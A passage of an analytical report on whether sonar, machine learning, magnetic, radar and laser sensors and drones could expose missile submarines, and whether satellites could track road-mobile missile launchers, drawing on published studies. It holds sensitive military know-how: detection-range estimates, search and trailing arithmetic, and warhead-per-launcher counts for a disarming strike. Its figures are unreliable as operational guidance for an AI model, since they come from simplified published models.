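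If better software lowers the threshold by 6 decibels, the tolerable loss rises to 66 decibels and the range doubles to 2,000 metres. Making the submarine 6 decibels quieter reduces the range to 1,000 metres again. Where the water traps sound in a layer, so that it spreads only sideways, the same 6-decibel improvement in software can quadruple the range, though 6 decibels of quieting still cancels the gain exactly.

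Published estimates of real detection ranges vary greatly. A 2021 Chinese naval study, cited by Stefanick, modelled how far away American arrays could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, between Okinawa and Miyako Island. Broadband processing adds up noise across many frequencies, while narrowband processing picks out steady tones, such as those from rotating machinery.

| Array | Processing | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
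|---|---|---|---|
| Towed behind a ship | Broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
| Towed behind a ship | Narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| Large seabed array | Broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
| Large seabed array | Narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

Missile submarines on patrol move slowly, so the slow column matters more. Stefanick expects much shorter ranges in shallow water. Even with a clear contact, a single passive array gives only the direction of the sound and, at best, a rough distance. A hunting submarine therefore has to manoeuvre and take several bearings to locate its target.

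A longer array or a longer listening time would also help, but only up to a point. The moving sea distorts sound, so the signals at the two ends of a very long array, or at the start and end of a long recording, don't match well enough to combine.

### Active sonar

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. It does not depend on the target making noise, so it has become more important as submarines have become quieter. The range of passive sonar, which only listens for the target's own noise, is now so short that nuclear submarines occasionally collide. In 2009 the British *Vanguard* and the French *Triomphant*, both missile submarines, hit each other in the Atlantic.

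Sound from an active sonar must travel to the submarine and back, so under spherical spreading the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. Improving the processing by 6 decibels therefore extends the range by about 40 per cent, whereas it would double the range of a passive sonar. A louder pulse helps only until unwanted echoes from the surface and the seabed drown out the submarine's echo. Stefanick gives typical ranges of 3.5 to 5 kilometres for a 10-kilohertz sonar in the Yellow Sea, depending on the season and the sonar's depth.

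The pulse also reveals the hunter. A submarine can usually hear it from much farther away than the hunter can detect the echo, so the captain has time to turn away. Coatings on the hull absorb part of the pulse. Navies can reduce their own exposure by separating the transmitter from the receivers, an arrangement known as multistatic sonar. The submarine's crew then hears the transmitter but cannot tell where the silent receivers are.

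### What machine learning does with sonar data

Most systems first convert a recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time. A pump or generator appears as a steady line. Other processing brings out the regular beat of the propeller blades. Sonar operators have long interpreted these pictures, a process that Hummel and colleagues describe as slow, costly and prone to error. Researchers now train neural networks to help with four tasks.

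*Denoising* removes background sound from a recording, but when the target is very faint, the network may remove it too or fill in a pattern it learned in training. *Detection* determines whether a vessel is present. *Classification* identifies what kind of vessel it is and sometimes which individual one. *Localisation* estimates where it is. Sound reaches a hydrophone both directly and by way of the surface or seabed, and the pattern of arrivals depends on the vessel's distance and depth. Researchers can simulate these patterns for many positions and train a network to match them. An estimate of depth would be especially useful because it would distinguish a submerged vessel from a merchant ship on the surface.

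Statisticians long ago worked out the best possible detector for a known signal in steady random noise, and a neural network can at most equal it. Networks have more room to improve detection when the noise is irregular or the signal is not known exactly, and both conditions are common at sea. Stefanick finds that the most successful systems combine neural networks with ocean physics and older signal processing, but that their performance still drops as the signal weakens relative to the noise. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, judges AI for passive sonar to be the only technology in the debate that can improve detection, and calls the advance evolutionary.

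### How well do the classifiers work?

Much of the public research uses the same two collections of recordings. ShipsEar has about three hours from the Atlantic coast near Vigo in Spain. DeepShip has about 47 hours from 265 vessels in Canada's Strait of Georgia, divided into cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs.

Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, trained small neural networks on five-second clips from both datasets. On ShipsEar, their best network classified 99.1 per cent of the test clips correctly. They distrusted this score because their version of the data does not show which clips come from the same recording. If clips from one recording end up in both the training and the test set, a network can score well by recognising that recording, including its background noise, without learning much about ships.

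The DeepShip data could be divided without splitting any recording between sets. The best test result with this division was a macro F1 score of 0.72. An F1 score falls when the model misses clips of a class or wrongly puts other clips in that class; macro F1 is the average over the classes, and a perfect score is 1. A network with 71 times as many parameters did slightly worse on the validation recordings, but pooling the results for all the clips in a recording raised a simpler model's score from 0.62 to 0.70.

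Soti and colleagues also tried to reproduce an earlier DeepShip result of 95 per cent accuracy. Their version reached 99 per cent on the recordings it had trained on and 62 per cent on new ones. The earlier publication leaves out some details of its method, so they could not say why their result was so much lower. But the 37-point gap suggests that their network had mostly memorised its training data.

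The same problem may affect *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* (2026), which adapts a large speech model to ship noise. Its DeepShip clips are divided almost exactly 80:10:10 into training, validation and test sets within every class. Because recordings differ in length, such exact proportions suggest that the researchers shuffled individual clips instead of keeping all clips from a recording in the same set. High scores from such a split would be weak evidence that the model can classify ships absent from its training data.

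### From merchant ships to quiet submarines

Even a reliable score on DeepShip would be a poor guide to performance on missile submarines. According to Hummel and colleagues, 80 to 85 per cent of a ship's noise comes from cavitation, which is bubbles forming and collapsing around the propeller. A slow, deep submarine largely avoids cavitation because water pressure keeps the bubbles from forming. A network trained on merchant ships therefore learns mostly from a sound that a patrolling submarine hardly makes.

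The recorded ships are also close by and much louder than submarines. DeepShip's recordings stop once a ship is more than two kilometres away. A small fishing boat at 140 decibels emits a thousand times the acoustic power of a submarine at 110 decibels, the upper end of the 1980s estimate for the American Ohio class.

Recordings of foreign missile submarines are scarce and secret, and none exist for a new class until someone gets close enough to make them. A vessel's sound also changes with its speed and state of repair. *From Signals to Evidence* (2026) lists ways to cope with too little labelled data, such as altering existing recordings to create new examples or adapting a model trained on other sounds. New collections such as *ONCship* (2026) add more recordings, but of ships rather than submarines. Chinese articles have described an AI system that would cut a submarine's chance of survival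 to 5 per cent. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute in London replied that this would require many layers of connected sensors and presumably a great deal of data on the target vessels' sounds.

Changing sea conditions make the shortage worse. *UA-Bench* (2026) notes that a real recording mixes the vessel's own sound with the effects of the water it travels through, and that researchers cannot vary one while holding the other constant. A network trained on recordings of a submarine from only one strait in winter may fail to recognise it elsewhere in summer. Simulated recordings avoid this problem, but the accuracy of the simulation limits how well a network trained on them performs.

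False alarms are probably the hardest obstacle. Every DeepShip clip contains a ship, so the classifier only has to identify which kind. When a sonar searches for submarines, nearly all its samples contain none, and its software may classify thousands or millions of samples an hour. If it classifies 100,000 an hour and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the empty ones, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms an hour. Checking whether a contact persists and moves like a submarine would eliminate many of them, but a faint submarine may not be detected often enough to pass that check.

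Navies have archives that universities lack, so secret systems may perform much better than public ones. The public accuracy scores do not show whether machine learning extends detection range, because they cannot be used in the sonar equation, and higher accuracy on tugs and tankers might not add any range. Researchers would have to report how much fainter a sound their network can detect than an older method can, at the same rate of false alarms. An improvement of 6 decibels on real submarine noise would be impressive.

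### Magnetic sensors

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an aircraft flying low overhead can measure the distortion even if the submarine is still and silent. But the distortion fades very quickly with distance. At distances much greater than the submarine's length, it falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts the signal to an eighth.

By the same rule, a sensor's range grows only with the cube root of its sensitivity. Even without noise, a sensor ten times as sensitive reaches a little over twice as far, and one a thousand times as sensitive reaches ten times as far. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, Coy (2025) doubts for this reason that quantum sensors will transform submarine hunting.

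Quantum magnetometers measure a magnetic field through its effect on things such as the energy levels of atoms or the current in a superconducting loop. Some are already used on aircraft. The Canadian company CAE makes one for US Navy helicopters that uses the spin of helium atoms, and claims it has a range of 1,200 metres. Other types are further from use. Superconducting sensors can measure the tiny magnetic fields of the human brain but need extreme cooling. Sensors based on trapped ions or very cold atoms are currently less sensitive than the helium type.

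Coy modelled the new American Columbia-class submarine as a steel ellipsoid and calculated its magnetism from its size, heading and position. The table shows the field strength in nanoteslas (billionths of a tesla) at several distances, calculated with Coy's simplified formula. The Earth's field is roughly 50,000 nanoteslas.

| Distance | Submarine's field | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 km | 0.12 nT | The range CAE claims for its detector |
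| 2.7 km | 0.01 nT | Noise left after filtering in one airborne study |
| 6 km | 0.001 nT | A range that some claim for new quantum sensors |
| 10 km | 0.0002 nT | Roughly the limit for a superconducting sensor without outside noise |

At the range CAE claims for its detector, a submarine's field is more than a hundred times stronger than the detector's internal noise, which is about 0.001 nanoteslas or less. The detector can register fields much too weak to attribute to a submarine. Coy concludes that the difficulty is identifying the source of a small change in the field. The 6-kilometre claim, which Stefanick mentions, has the same problem, because at that distance the submarine's field would be about a tenth of the noise that remained in the airborne study.

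The noise comes from the aircraft's own metal and electric motors, from solar weather, and from waves of salty, conducting water, which create magnetic fields of their own. Cables, wrecks and lost shipping containers can also look like targets. Machine learning may help more here than a more sensitive sensor would. SIGNAL Media's *A Submarine Attraction* describes MAGNETO, a project that the US Navy funded at Charles River Analytics. Its software first determines whether a submarine is present, then classifies its type, and finally estimates its depth, speed and length. Todd Jennings, who leads the project, says it detects submarines where traditional methods would fail. But the submarines were simulated, and at the time of the interview the team had not yet recorded data over open water. The cube law applies to such software too, so cutting the remaining noise tenfold would extend a 2.7-kilometre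 range to about 6 kilometres.

Navies can also reduce a submarine's magnetic signature. They periodically demagnetise hulls, and the Soviet Union built some hulls of titanium. Lisman (2019), in *Non-acoustic Submarine Detection*, says onboard electromagnets can mask 99 per cent of the signature. But because the field weakens with the cube of distance, a hundredfold reduction shortens the detection range by a factor of less than five.

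The Washington think tank CSIS is much more confident than Coy about quantum technology. Its *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* predicts that the first country to field the technology will eliminate the advantage of submarines, and notes that prototypes are already being tested. A working prototype shows that a sensor can operate outside the laboratory, but to answer Coy's objection about distance and noise, it would have to find a submarine at sea from several kilometres away.

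### Radar and submarine wakes

Synthetic aperture radar makes images through cloud and at night, but at sea it shows only the surface. A moving submarine pushes up a slight hump of water above it and trails a V-shaped pattern of waves. Its turbulent wake and the underwater waves it sets off may also reach the surface some distance behind it and change how rough the water appears in the radar image.

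These traces depend heavily on speed and depth. Lisman reports that an Ohio-class submarine moving at 10 metres per second, 100 metres down, raises the surface by only 1.6 centimetres. In simple theory, the height of this hump grows with the square of the speed, so at 2.5 metres per second, closer to the speed of a quiet patrol, it would be about one millimetre. Satellite radar cannot detect a rise that small, especially among ordinary waves.

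American and Soviet scientists worked on detecting submarine wakes by radar from the 1970s. In a 2017 Chinese simulation quoted by Stefanick, a radar image could reveal a wake under the right conditions, but the chance dropped dramatically if the submarine was slow or deep, or the wind was strong. A more optimistic article from City St George's, a university in London, lists radar satellites among the tools that will make even the quietest submarines harder to hide. This is plausible for a fast submarine near the surface, but Stefanick knows of no evidence that a satellite can reliably detect a slow, deep one without many false alarms. 19FortyFive's *China’s Quantum and Kelvin Wake Sensors Could Change Submarine Warfare* reports that Chinese researchers also claim to detect faint magnetic traces of wakes, but calls the technique unproven.

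A neural network might recognise submarine wakes that an analyst would overlook in radar images, if the wakes leave some trace there. To learn what that trace looks like, the network would need many radar images of places where a deep submarine was known to be. A navy could collect them by tracking its own submarines, though the wakes of foreign submarines might differ.

### Lasers

Lidar sends pulses of laser light into the water and times the reflections. Blue-green light penetrates water best. A submarine shows up as a reflection that arrives too early, or as a dark gap where its hull has absorbed the light. Lisman puts lidar's greatest depth at about 200 metres, with some projections of 500.

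Going deeper is hard because each metre of water removes a fixed share of the remaining light. If that share were 5 per cent, for example, about one part in 29,000 of the light would survive the trip down to 100 metres and back, and one part in 800 million would survive the trip to 200 metres and back. Doubling the depth would therefore require a laser almost 30,000 times as powerful or a detector that much more sensitive, and murky coastal water would be worse.

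A laser on a satellite faces further difficulties. The satellite moves at about 7,000 metres per second, and Stefanick assumes that the laser would have to hit a submarine 10 metres wide with at least three pulses to distinguish it from the background, which requires around 2,000 pulses a second. At one joule per pulse, roughly the minimum for a measurable reflection from the ocean, the laser would need two kilowatts of power, while laser weapons start at about ten kilowatts. Any other object of similar width could produce a false contact. Clouds block the light altogether, and they cover between half and nearly four fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

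## Will the oceans become transparent to missile submarines?

The oceans would be "transparent", as the term is usually meant, if a navy could find and track any submarine, anywhere. Most sensors can detect a slow, deep submarine only from within a few kilometres, so transparency depends on how many sensors a navy can put to sea, where it puts them and how long they can stay there.

### The arithmetic of search

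A sensor that detects every submarine within 10 kilometres, an optimistic range for a quiet one, covers about 314 square kilometres. American missile submarines patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. Covering 30 million would take about 115,000 such sensors, allowing for the overlap needed to avoid gaps. Doubling the detection range, as a 6-decibel improvement in software might do, would divide that number by four.

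A submarine that has shaken off its pursuer also keeps moving. At 5 knots (about 9 kilometres an hour), it could be anywhere in an area of 270 square kilometres after one hour. After a day, the area is about 155,000 square kilometres, roughly 500 times what the sensor can cover.

Moving hunters need fewer sensors but more time. Stefanick considers a search for five missile submarines in a bastion of 3 million square kilometres, about the size of Russia's or China's patrol areas. Each missile submarine keeps to its own fifth of the bastion, and the attacker, who knows the boundaries, sends two attack submarines into each fifth. An attack submarine that moves at 10 kilometres an hour and hears everything within 10 kilometres on either side sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour, so each pair needs 63 days to cover its 600,000 square kilometres.

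If the missile submarines sat still, the hunters would have found all five by then. But a moving submarine can enter water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of finding it within a time *t* is then roughly 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the 63 days of a full sweep. That gives 63 per cent after one sweep and about 95 per cent after 180 days. The chance of finding all five is 77 per cent within 180 days and only about 10 per cent within 60.

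These assumptions favour the hunters by leaving out false alarms, decoys and a defending navy. Software that doubled the hunters' detection range would halve the search times, but a three-month search would still be useless for a surprise attack. Stefanick expects the same search to take about ten times as long against American submarines, whose patrol areas are about ten times larger.

### Waiting outside the port

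An attacker can avoid the search by waiting outside a port or in a strait the submarine must pass through. The Miyako Strait is about 250 kilometres wide, so 13 sensors with a 10-kilometre radius would reach across it. Drones could wait near a port for weeks without risking a crew, and seabed arrays could listen for years.

Once the submarine has passed, something has to follow it. One shortcut would be to attach a beacon to its hull. Stefanick thinks this is very unlikely to work, because a beacon loud enough for the attacker to hear would also alert the submarine's own navy, which could inspect hulls with underwater robots.

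Without a beacon, the hunter has to trail its target by passive sonar. It can work out the target's distance reliably only if it can move faster than the target while staying quiet. American attack submarines had this advantage over Soviet missile submarines. Stefanick thinks they are very unlikely to regain it against Russia and China.

A drone would need enough energy to keep up with a submarine. The first three rows of the table come from Horowitz (2026), *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a US congressional commission. The last row comes from a Chinese naval academy's study, cited by Stefanick, of an American drone refitted with a hydrogen–oxygen power source. The final column divides each drone's stated range by 5 knots to estimate how long it could follow a submarine moving at that speed, assuming the drone's range would be the same at 5 knots.

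| Drone | Length | Speed | Range | Time following at 5 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Chinese type | 40 m | 37 km/h (claimed) | 18,500 km | 83 days |
| Orca (United States) | 26 m | 15 km/h | 12,000 km | 54 days |
| Ghost Shark (Australia) | 12 m | 13 km/h | 1,600 km | 7 days |
| Refitted drone in Chinese study | 8 m | 9 km/h | 2,780 km | 12 days |

Noise and limited energy could keep even the largest drones from following a submarine for much of a patrol. Long-range drones such as the Orca family get their endurance from diesel engines, which are noisy. Travelling fast also uses a great deal of energy. At 19 kilometres an hour, the drone in the Chinese study would run out of energy after 560 kilometres, or a little more than a day. A nuclear submarine could outrun the drone but would make more noise doing so.

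A small reactor would solve the energy problem, but Stefanick argues that making it quiet enough would push the drone's size and price towards those of an attack submarine. Underwater gliders can last a very long time by drawing energy from temperature differences in the sea, but *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that they are too slow to keep up with a submarine.

### Handing over the trail

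Drones with short endurance could trail a submarine in relays. Because nobody knows in advance where the submarine will go, a replacement has to be within signalling range wherever the first drone runs low on power. If drones can signal over 10 kilometres, a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres needs about 100,000 of them on station, with many more in transit or under repair. Longer-lasting batteries would not reduce the number on station, because that number depends on the signalling range. Stefanick considers even 10 kilometres generous, since a signal that loud would probably reveal the drone to the submarine.

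The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* is more optimistic about drones, suggesting that they could surface to report, or exchange data and recharge at underwater stations. Both would help a drone watching a port, but a drone following a submarine would have to break off each time, and the area it must search when it returns grows with the square of the time it was away.

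AI could help most with autonomy. A drone far from home must cope with reefs, fishing nets, changing currents and decoys without asking for instructions. Stefanick counted this among the serious obstacles in early 2025, but software will probably remove it sooner than the others. Better software helps much less with energy or the difficulty of sending data through water.

Communication also limits how well AI can combine data from many sensors. Each sensor can process its own data and send a short report when it detects a possible submarine. This needs little bandwidth but discards faint signals that might have revealed a submarine when combined with other sensors' data. Sending the raw data to a central computer works better for weak signals. Seabed cables can carry that data, but acoustic links between drones are far too slow.

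False alarms also make it harder to track submarines after detection. A tracking program links contacts into the path of a possible submarine, and a series of false contacts can produce a convincing path for a submarine that does not exist. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that, above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power.

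### China's Transparent Ocean programme

China has the most openly described plan for a large surveillance network. According to Horowitz, its "Transparent Ocean" strategy has five layers:

- seabed observatories and listening arrays joined by cable;
- buoys that relay data by sound, satellite or mobile network;
- ships and aircraft;
- ocean-observing satellites;
- an AI system, called the "Deep Blue Brain", that would combine the data.

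In *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer see an early demonstration of this network in an August 2025 exercise near Vladivostok, where Chinese and Russian forces shared tracks and ocean data in real time. The exercise shows progress in linking ships and aircraft, which can use radio. Horowitz judges that the system as a whole is still in research and prototyping, and thinks an AI-enabled transparent ocean is unlikely because underwater communication is difficult.

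Parts of a smaller network already exist. China completed a fibre-optic listening array in 2010, and in 2017 state media announced about $300 million over five years for surveillance of the South and East China Seas, where China's own missile submarines patrol. Brookes (2026), commander of the US Office of Naval Intelligence, lists protecting those submarines among the defensive purposes of Chinese undersea warfare. The network therefore threatens American attack submarines near China much more than American missile submarines in the open ocean, and it could make China's deterrent safer.

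The simulation behind the 5 per cent survival figure also concerns a local hunt. Chen reports in *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%* that Meng Hao and colleagues at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute published it in August 2025. Their software combines data from sonar buoys dropped by helicopters, underwater sensors, radar, and measurements of temperature and salinity to direct the search. According to DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025), it found the submarine in about 95 per cent of simulations, even when the submarine zigzagged or released decoys.

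A result like this shows that the software makes good decisions in a simulated ocean. The programmers chose each sensor's range and how the submarine would try to escape, so the result cannot show whether real sensors would detect a real submarine. RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* treats it as support for the idea of layered, AI-assisted defence. Because the method needs so much equipment in place, RUSI expects it to work mainly in narrow passages and waters that China already controls. Even if the 95 per cent figure held at sea and applied independently to each of ten submarines, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one escaped.

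### The Australian forecast

The best-known prediction of transparency is the Australian National University study *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), which puts the chance that the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s at 80 per cent. Bradbury and colleagues expect a dense mesh of sensors that would register sound, magnetism, wakes, chemicals and even biological traces, and they conclude that the task of hiding from it "may be insuperable".

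The 80 per cent figure combines expert opinions. At a workshop in 2019, the team picked ten issues, including batteries, underwater communication, ocean modelling and submarine countermeasures. They started each at even odds and judged how strongly progress on one would affect another. They then drew opinions from 16 publications and used software to merge everything into one probability. The result fell to 71 per cent for a searcher without the West's helpful geography and rose to 88 per cent if submarines made no progress in hiding.

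The software could hardly have produced a low number from these inputs. The team recorded 26 opinions about whether the technologies needed for detection would succeed, and rated 23 at 90 per cent and three at 65. A single 2015 think-tank report by Bryan Clark supplied evidence on eight of the ten issues. The evidence for a 90 per cent chance that new sensors will detect quiet submarines includes a paper on finding sharks from DNA in seawater. The calculation leaves out detection range, the number of sensors and cost.

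Bradbury and colleagues were open about their method and warned against treating their numbers as precise. They also defined transparency as the ability to detect a submarine, not necessarily to follow it. It is fair to expect some surprises over their longer horizon, since few people can foresee the sensors of the 2050s. But another study in the same university project, by the naval historian Norman Friedman, concluded that missile submarines would probably become less vulnerable.

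City St George's published an article suggesting that by the 2030s sensors may make the oceans as transparent as radar made the skies in the twentieth century, with seabed communication cables also serving as microphones. The version in the UK Defence Journal describes this vision as "technically ambitious".

### The case that submarines will stay hidden

In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez examines what each proposed sensor could physically do and finds it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will emerge in the coming decades. Sanchez argues that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors would improve things that do not currently limit detection, and that lasers and satellites would need advances far beyond anything that looks plausible. The remaining candidate is AI for passive sonar, where the published results point to gradual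 improvement.

This is stronger evidence than a poll of expert expectations because other researchers can check the estimates sensor by sensor. The estimates are weakest on AI, because navies do not publish their best algorithms and AI is improving quickly. To cover 30 million square kilometres with 1,000 sensors, each would need a range of about 100 kilometres. If sound spreads equally in all directions, algorithms would have to make the sensors roughly a hundred times more sensitive, a gain of 20 decibels, to extend their range from 10 kilometres to 100. Where the sea traps sound in a layer, 10 decibels would be enough, though the submarine's sound would still have to be distinguishable from other noise in the ocean.

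Stefanick accepts that sensors, drones and AI will improve but expects them to help the defender more. A state protecting a bastion can lay cables, recharge its drones nearby and use active sonar without worrying about being heard. It can also record the local background noise all year and train its software on the recordings. The intruder has to bring its equipment from far away and stay silent.

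Searching also exposes an attack submarine, because the longer it looks for its target, the more likely it is to pass one of the defender's sensors. If each side finds the other's submarine at random, the chance that the defender does so first is the defender's rate of discovery divided by the sum of the two rates. A defender with enough sensors to make discoveries three times as often as the attacker would find the attack submarine first three times out of four.

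A missile submarine that is being trailed can expose its pursuer by leading it past a sensor field, a practice that Cold War analysts called "delousing". Russia has been developing a seabed surveillance system called Harmony for its northern waters, and both Russia and China hold large stocks of naval mines that could threaten intruders.

This argument is most convincing for a long war. In peacetime, a defender that discovers a foreign submarine in international waters can harass it but can hardly sink it, so an attacker might still trail several missile submarines until a surprise attack. Intruders can use the new technology too. Stefanick cites a 2023 Hudson Institute study in which Clark and Timothy Walton urge the US Navy to fight its way into the bastions with decoys, jamming and drones. Intruders would still have to supply that equipment over a much longer distance than the defender.

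### Decoys, jamming and a noisier sea

A decoy can be as simple as an underwater loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine. Shallow water removes the high frequencies that might expose the fake, so the decoy is most convincing at long range. If a hunter meets a false contact after every ten hours of searching and needs ten hours to investigate each one, finding the real submarine takes twice as long. In Stefanick's example, the search would take about a year instead of 180 days.

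Russia's Rubin design bureau has advertised a more elaborate decoy, a drone called Surrogat-W that can imitate a submarine, lay a false trail and search with active sonar while the real submarine stays quiet. Its stated range of over 1,400 kilometres would cover large parts of a bastion. Nobody outside Russia can confirm that the drone works. Generative AI could produce more varied fake sounds, but Stefanick expects only a modest gain because recordings already work well.

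Defenders can also attack the network. They can drown out listening arrays with loud noise, use false radar echoes to create fake wakes in satellite images, and cut the cables that seabed networks depend on. An ocean-wide system would take years to build, and its construction would be visible, so defenders would have time to prepare these measures.

The sea is changing, mostly in ways that favour submarines. Warming shortens sonar ranges in most of the areas simulated in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024). In the Barents Sea, growing ship traffic has recently been raising background noise by about 10 decibels a decade. If sound spreads spherically, an extra 10 decibels of noise cuts a passive sonar's range to about a third, more than cancelling a 6-decibel gain from better software. The noise also shortens the range of the defender's passive sonar, but the defender can switch on active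 sonar.

### Three fleets compared

The United States relies on distance and quietness. Its Ohio-class submarines are probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world, and they patrol alone, without ships or aircraft to guard them. Stefanick calls those at sea "essentially invulnerable" for the next 20 years and beyond. But in March 2026 Vice Admiral Richard Seif, who commands the US submarine force, warned that China is working to narrow the American "stealth margin" (IANS, *China closing undersea gap, US warns*, 2026).

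Russia keeps its missile submarines in bastions in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk. The ships, aircraft and attack submarines that guard these bastions cannot fight elsewhere. The newer Borei class of missile submarine may be almost as quiet as American submarines. US naval intelligence has rated it only slightly noisier than Russia's Severodvinsk attack submarine, which an American general described in 2021 as "nearly on a par with ours".

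China's fleet is the most exposed of the three. US naval intelligence judged in 2009 that China's Type 094 missile submarine was easier to detect than Russia's Akula class, an attack submarine of the 1980s. Chinese sources have described the Type 094 as about as quiet as the American Los Angeles class, and the latest versions are quieter. RUSI reports that in 2018 the Japanese navy easily picked up the steady tones of a Type 093A, a related Chinese attack submarine, near the Senkaku Islands, although it was probably moving slowly.

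RUSI considers the Bashi Channel, south of Taiwan, the only exit deep enough for Chinese submarines to reach the Pacific safely, and an opponent can watch it. But the submarines have less need to leave Chinese waters than they used to. China's older submarine-launched missile has a range of about 7,000 kilometres, too short to reach most of the United States from those waters. The newer JL-3 has a range of more than 10,000 kilometres and could hit much of the American west coast from the Bohai Sea, close to Beijing. China is also developing a larger and quieter submarine, the Type 096.

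Even the Type 094 is hard to find once it has disappeared. James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the US Navy could not count on finding Chinese missile submarines after a crisis had begun. He therefore wanted an American submarine to follow each of them from the start of every patrol. The United States had 50 attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985, and in a war over Taiwan it would also need them to sink invasion ships and protect its aircraft carriers.

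## Can satellites track mobile missile launchers?

Satellites can look at any road in the world, so a missile launcher on land has less natural cover than a submarine at sea. But as *A Stable Nuclear Future?* notes, a disarming strike depends on locating the whole force at once and in real time, which takes more than occasional sightings.

### What satellites can and cannot see

Optical satellites take ordinary photographs. The American company Planet has 21 SkySat satellites, which show details half a metre across and can photograph the same place about six times a day, according to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024). At that resolution, an 18-metre launcher is 36 pixels long and five wide. Planet's smaller Dove satellites photograph the whole Earth every day, but their resolution is four metres, so the same launcher is only four or five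 pixels long.

Satellite photographs require daylight and a fairly clear sky, which coincide over land in about 30 per cent of hours on average. Places far apart are rarely clear at the same time. Fetter and Sankaran checked weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found only 64 hours in 2021 when a satellite could have photographed all four. They conclude that even continuous optical coverage should not seriously threaten a nuclear deterrent. Infrared cameras work at night, but heavy cloud blocks them too.

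Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines the echoes a satellite receives at many points along its orbit, which produces images as sharp as a much larger antenna would. It can scan a wide area coarsely or keep its beam on one spot for a detailed image. It works best on stationary objects.

Ground moving target indication (GMTI) detects moving vehicles. When a vehicle moves towards or away from the radar, its echo comes back at a slightly different frequency from that of the ground around it. The difference is hard to measure from orbit because the satellite's own motion shifts every echo far more. A launcher moving at 20 kilometres an hour travels at less than a thousandth of the satellite's speed. Even so, the Canadian satellite RADARSAT-2 has detected cars moving at 8 kilometres an hour.

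Radar in its moving-target mode (GMTI) loses a launcher that stops, so it has to switch to its imaging mode (SAR) to check whether the launcher is still there. Neither mode can detect a launcher inside a tunnel or behind a steep hill, and the short wavelengths that suit detailed imaging do not penetrate dense trees.

### From a sighting to an unbroken track

The revisit time is the interval between two satellite looks at the same place. If it is 24 minutes, a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour can cover 24 kilometres between looks, so by the second look it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,800 square kilometres.

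Limiting the search to roads makes it much smaller. At China's average road density in the early 2000s, 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre, the circle contains about 310 kilometres of road. If those roads carry one heavy truck per kilometre, the attacker still has about 310 vehicles to check. An attacker that fires without looking again must also allow for the missile's flight time. If the flight takes 14 minutes, the launcher can be 38 kilometres away when the warheads arrive, and the circle grows to contain about 770 kilometres of road.

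More frequent satellite observations make a launcher much easier to track, because the area it could have reached grows with the square of the time between them. With observations six minutes apart, the roads within the launcher's reach would total only about 19 kilometres.

Tracking a whole force is harder still. If a system has a 99 per cent chance of keeping track of any one launcher for an hour, and its failures are independent, it has an 82 per cent chance of tracking all 20 launchers in a force of that size, but only a 13 per cent chance of tracking all 200 in a larger one. North Korea has more than 200 launchers for its short- and medium-range missiles, according to 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026). Those missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so an attacker might have to track every launcher.

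### Li Bin's study of Chinese launchers

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) examined whether China's DF-31, then a new road-mobile missile, could survive an American nuclear attack. Li estimated from photographs that the loaded launcher weighed about 56 tonnes, roughly half as much as a Soviet SS-25 launcher and just within the limit for ordinary Chinese roads. Li suspected that China had accepted a smaller warhead and a shorter range to make the DF-31 light enough.

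The first half of the study assumes that the United States already knows where the launchers are. In this scenario, the United States fires missiles from submarines 4,000 kilometres away, and the launchers keep driving during the 14-minute flight. Each 100-kiloton warhead destroys any launcher within 2.9 kilometres, so it covers 5.75 kilometres of road. The table shows how many warheads the United States needs for each launcher.

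| Launcher's speed | Average Chinese road density | Very dense roads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 |

Li assumed that China would have 20 such missiles. The United States then had 1,632 warheads of this type on submarines, enough to target all 20 missiles even if each required 80 warheads. Mobility alone would not protect so small a force once the attacker had found it.

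The result depends heavily on the number of launchers. An attack using 16 warheads per launcher would need 1,600 warheads for 100 launchers, or about 90 per cent of those the United States now deploys. China has continued to develop its mobile force, and Asia Times reports that Beijing paraded another road-mobile intercontinental missile, the DF-61, in September 2025.

In the second half, the launchers try to avoid being found. Li tested them against a planned American constellation of 21 radar satellites and had them drive at 20 kilometres an hour, because slow vehicles are harder to detect with ground moving target indication (GMTI). Three things interfered with tracking.

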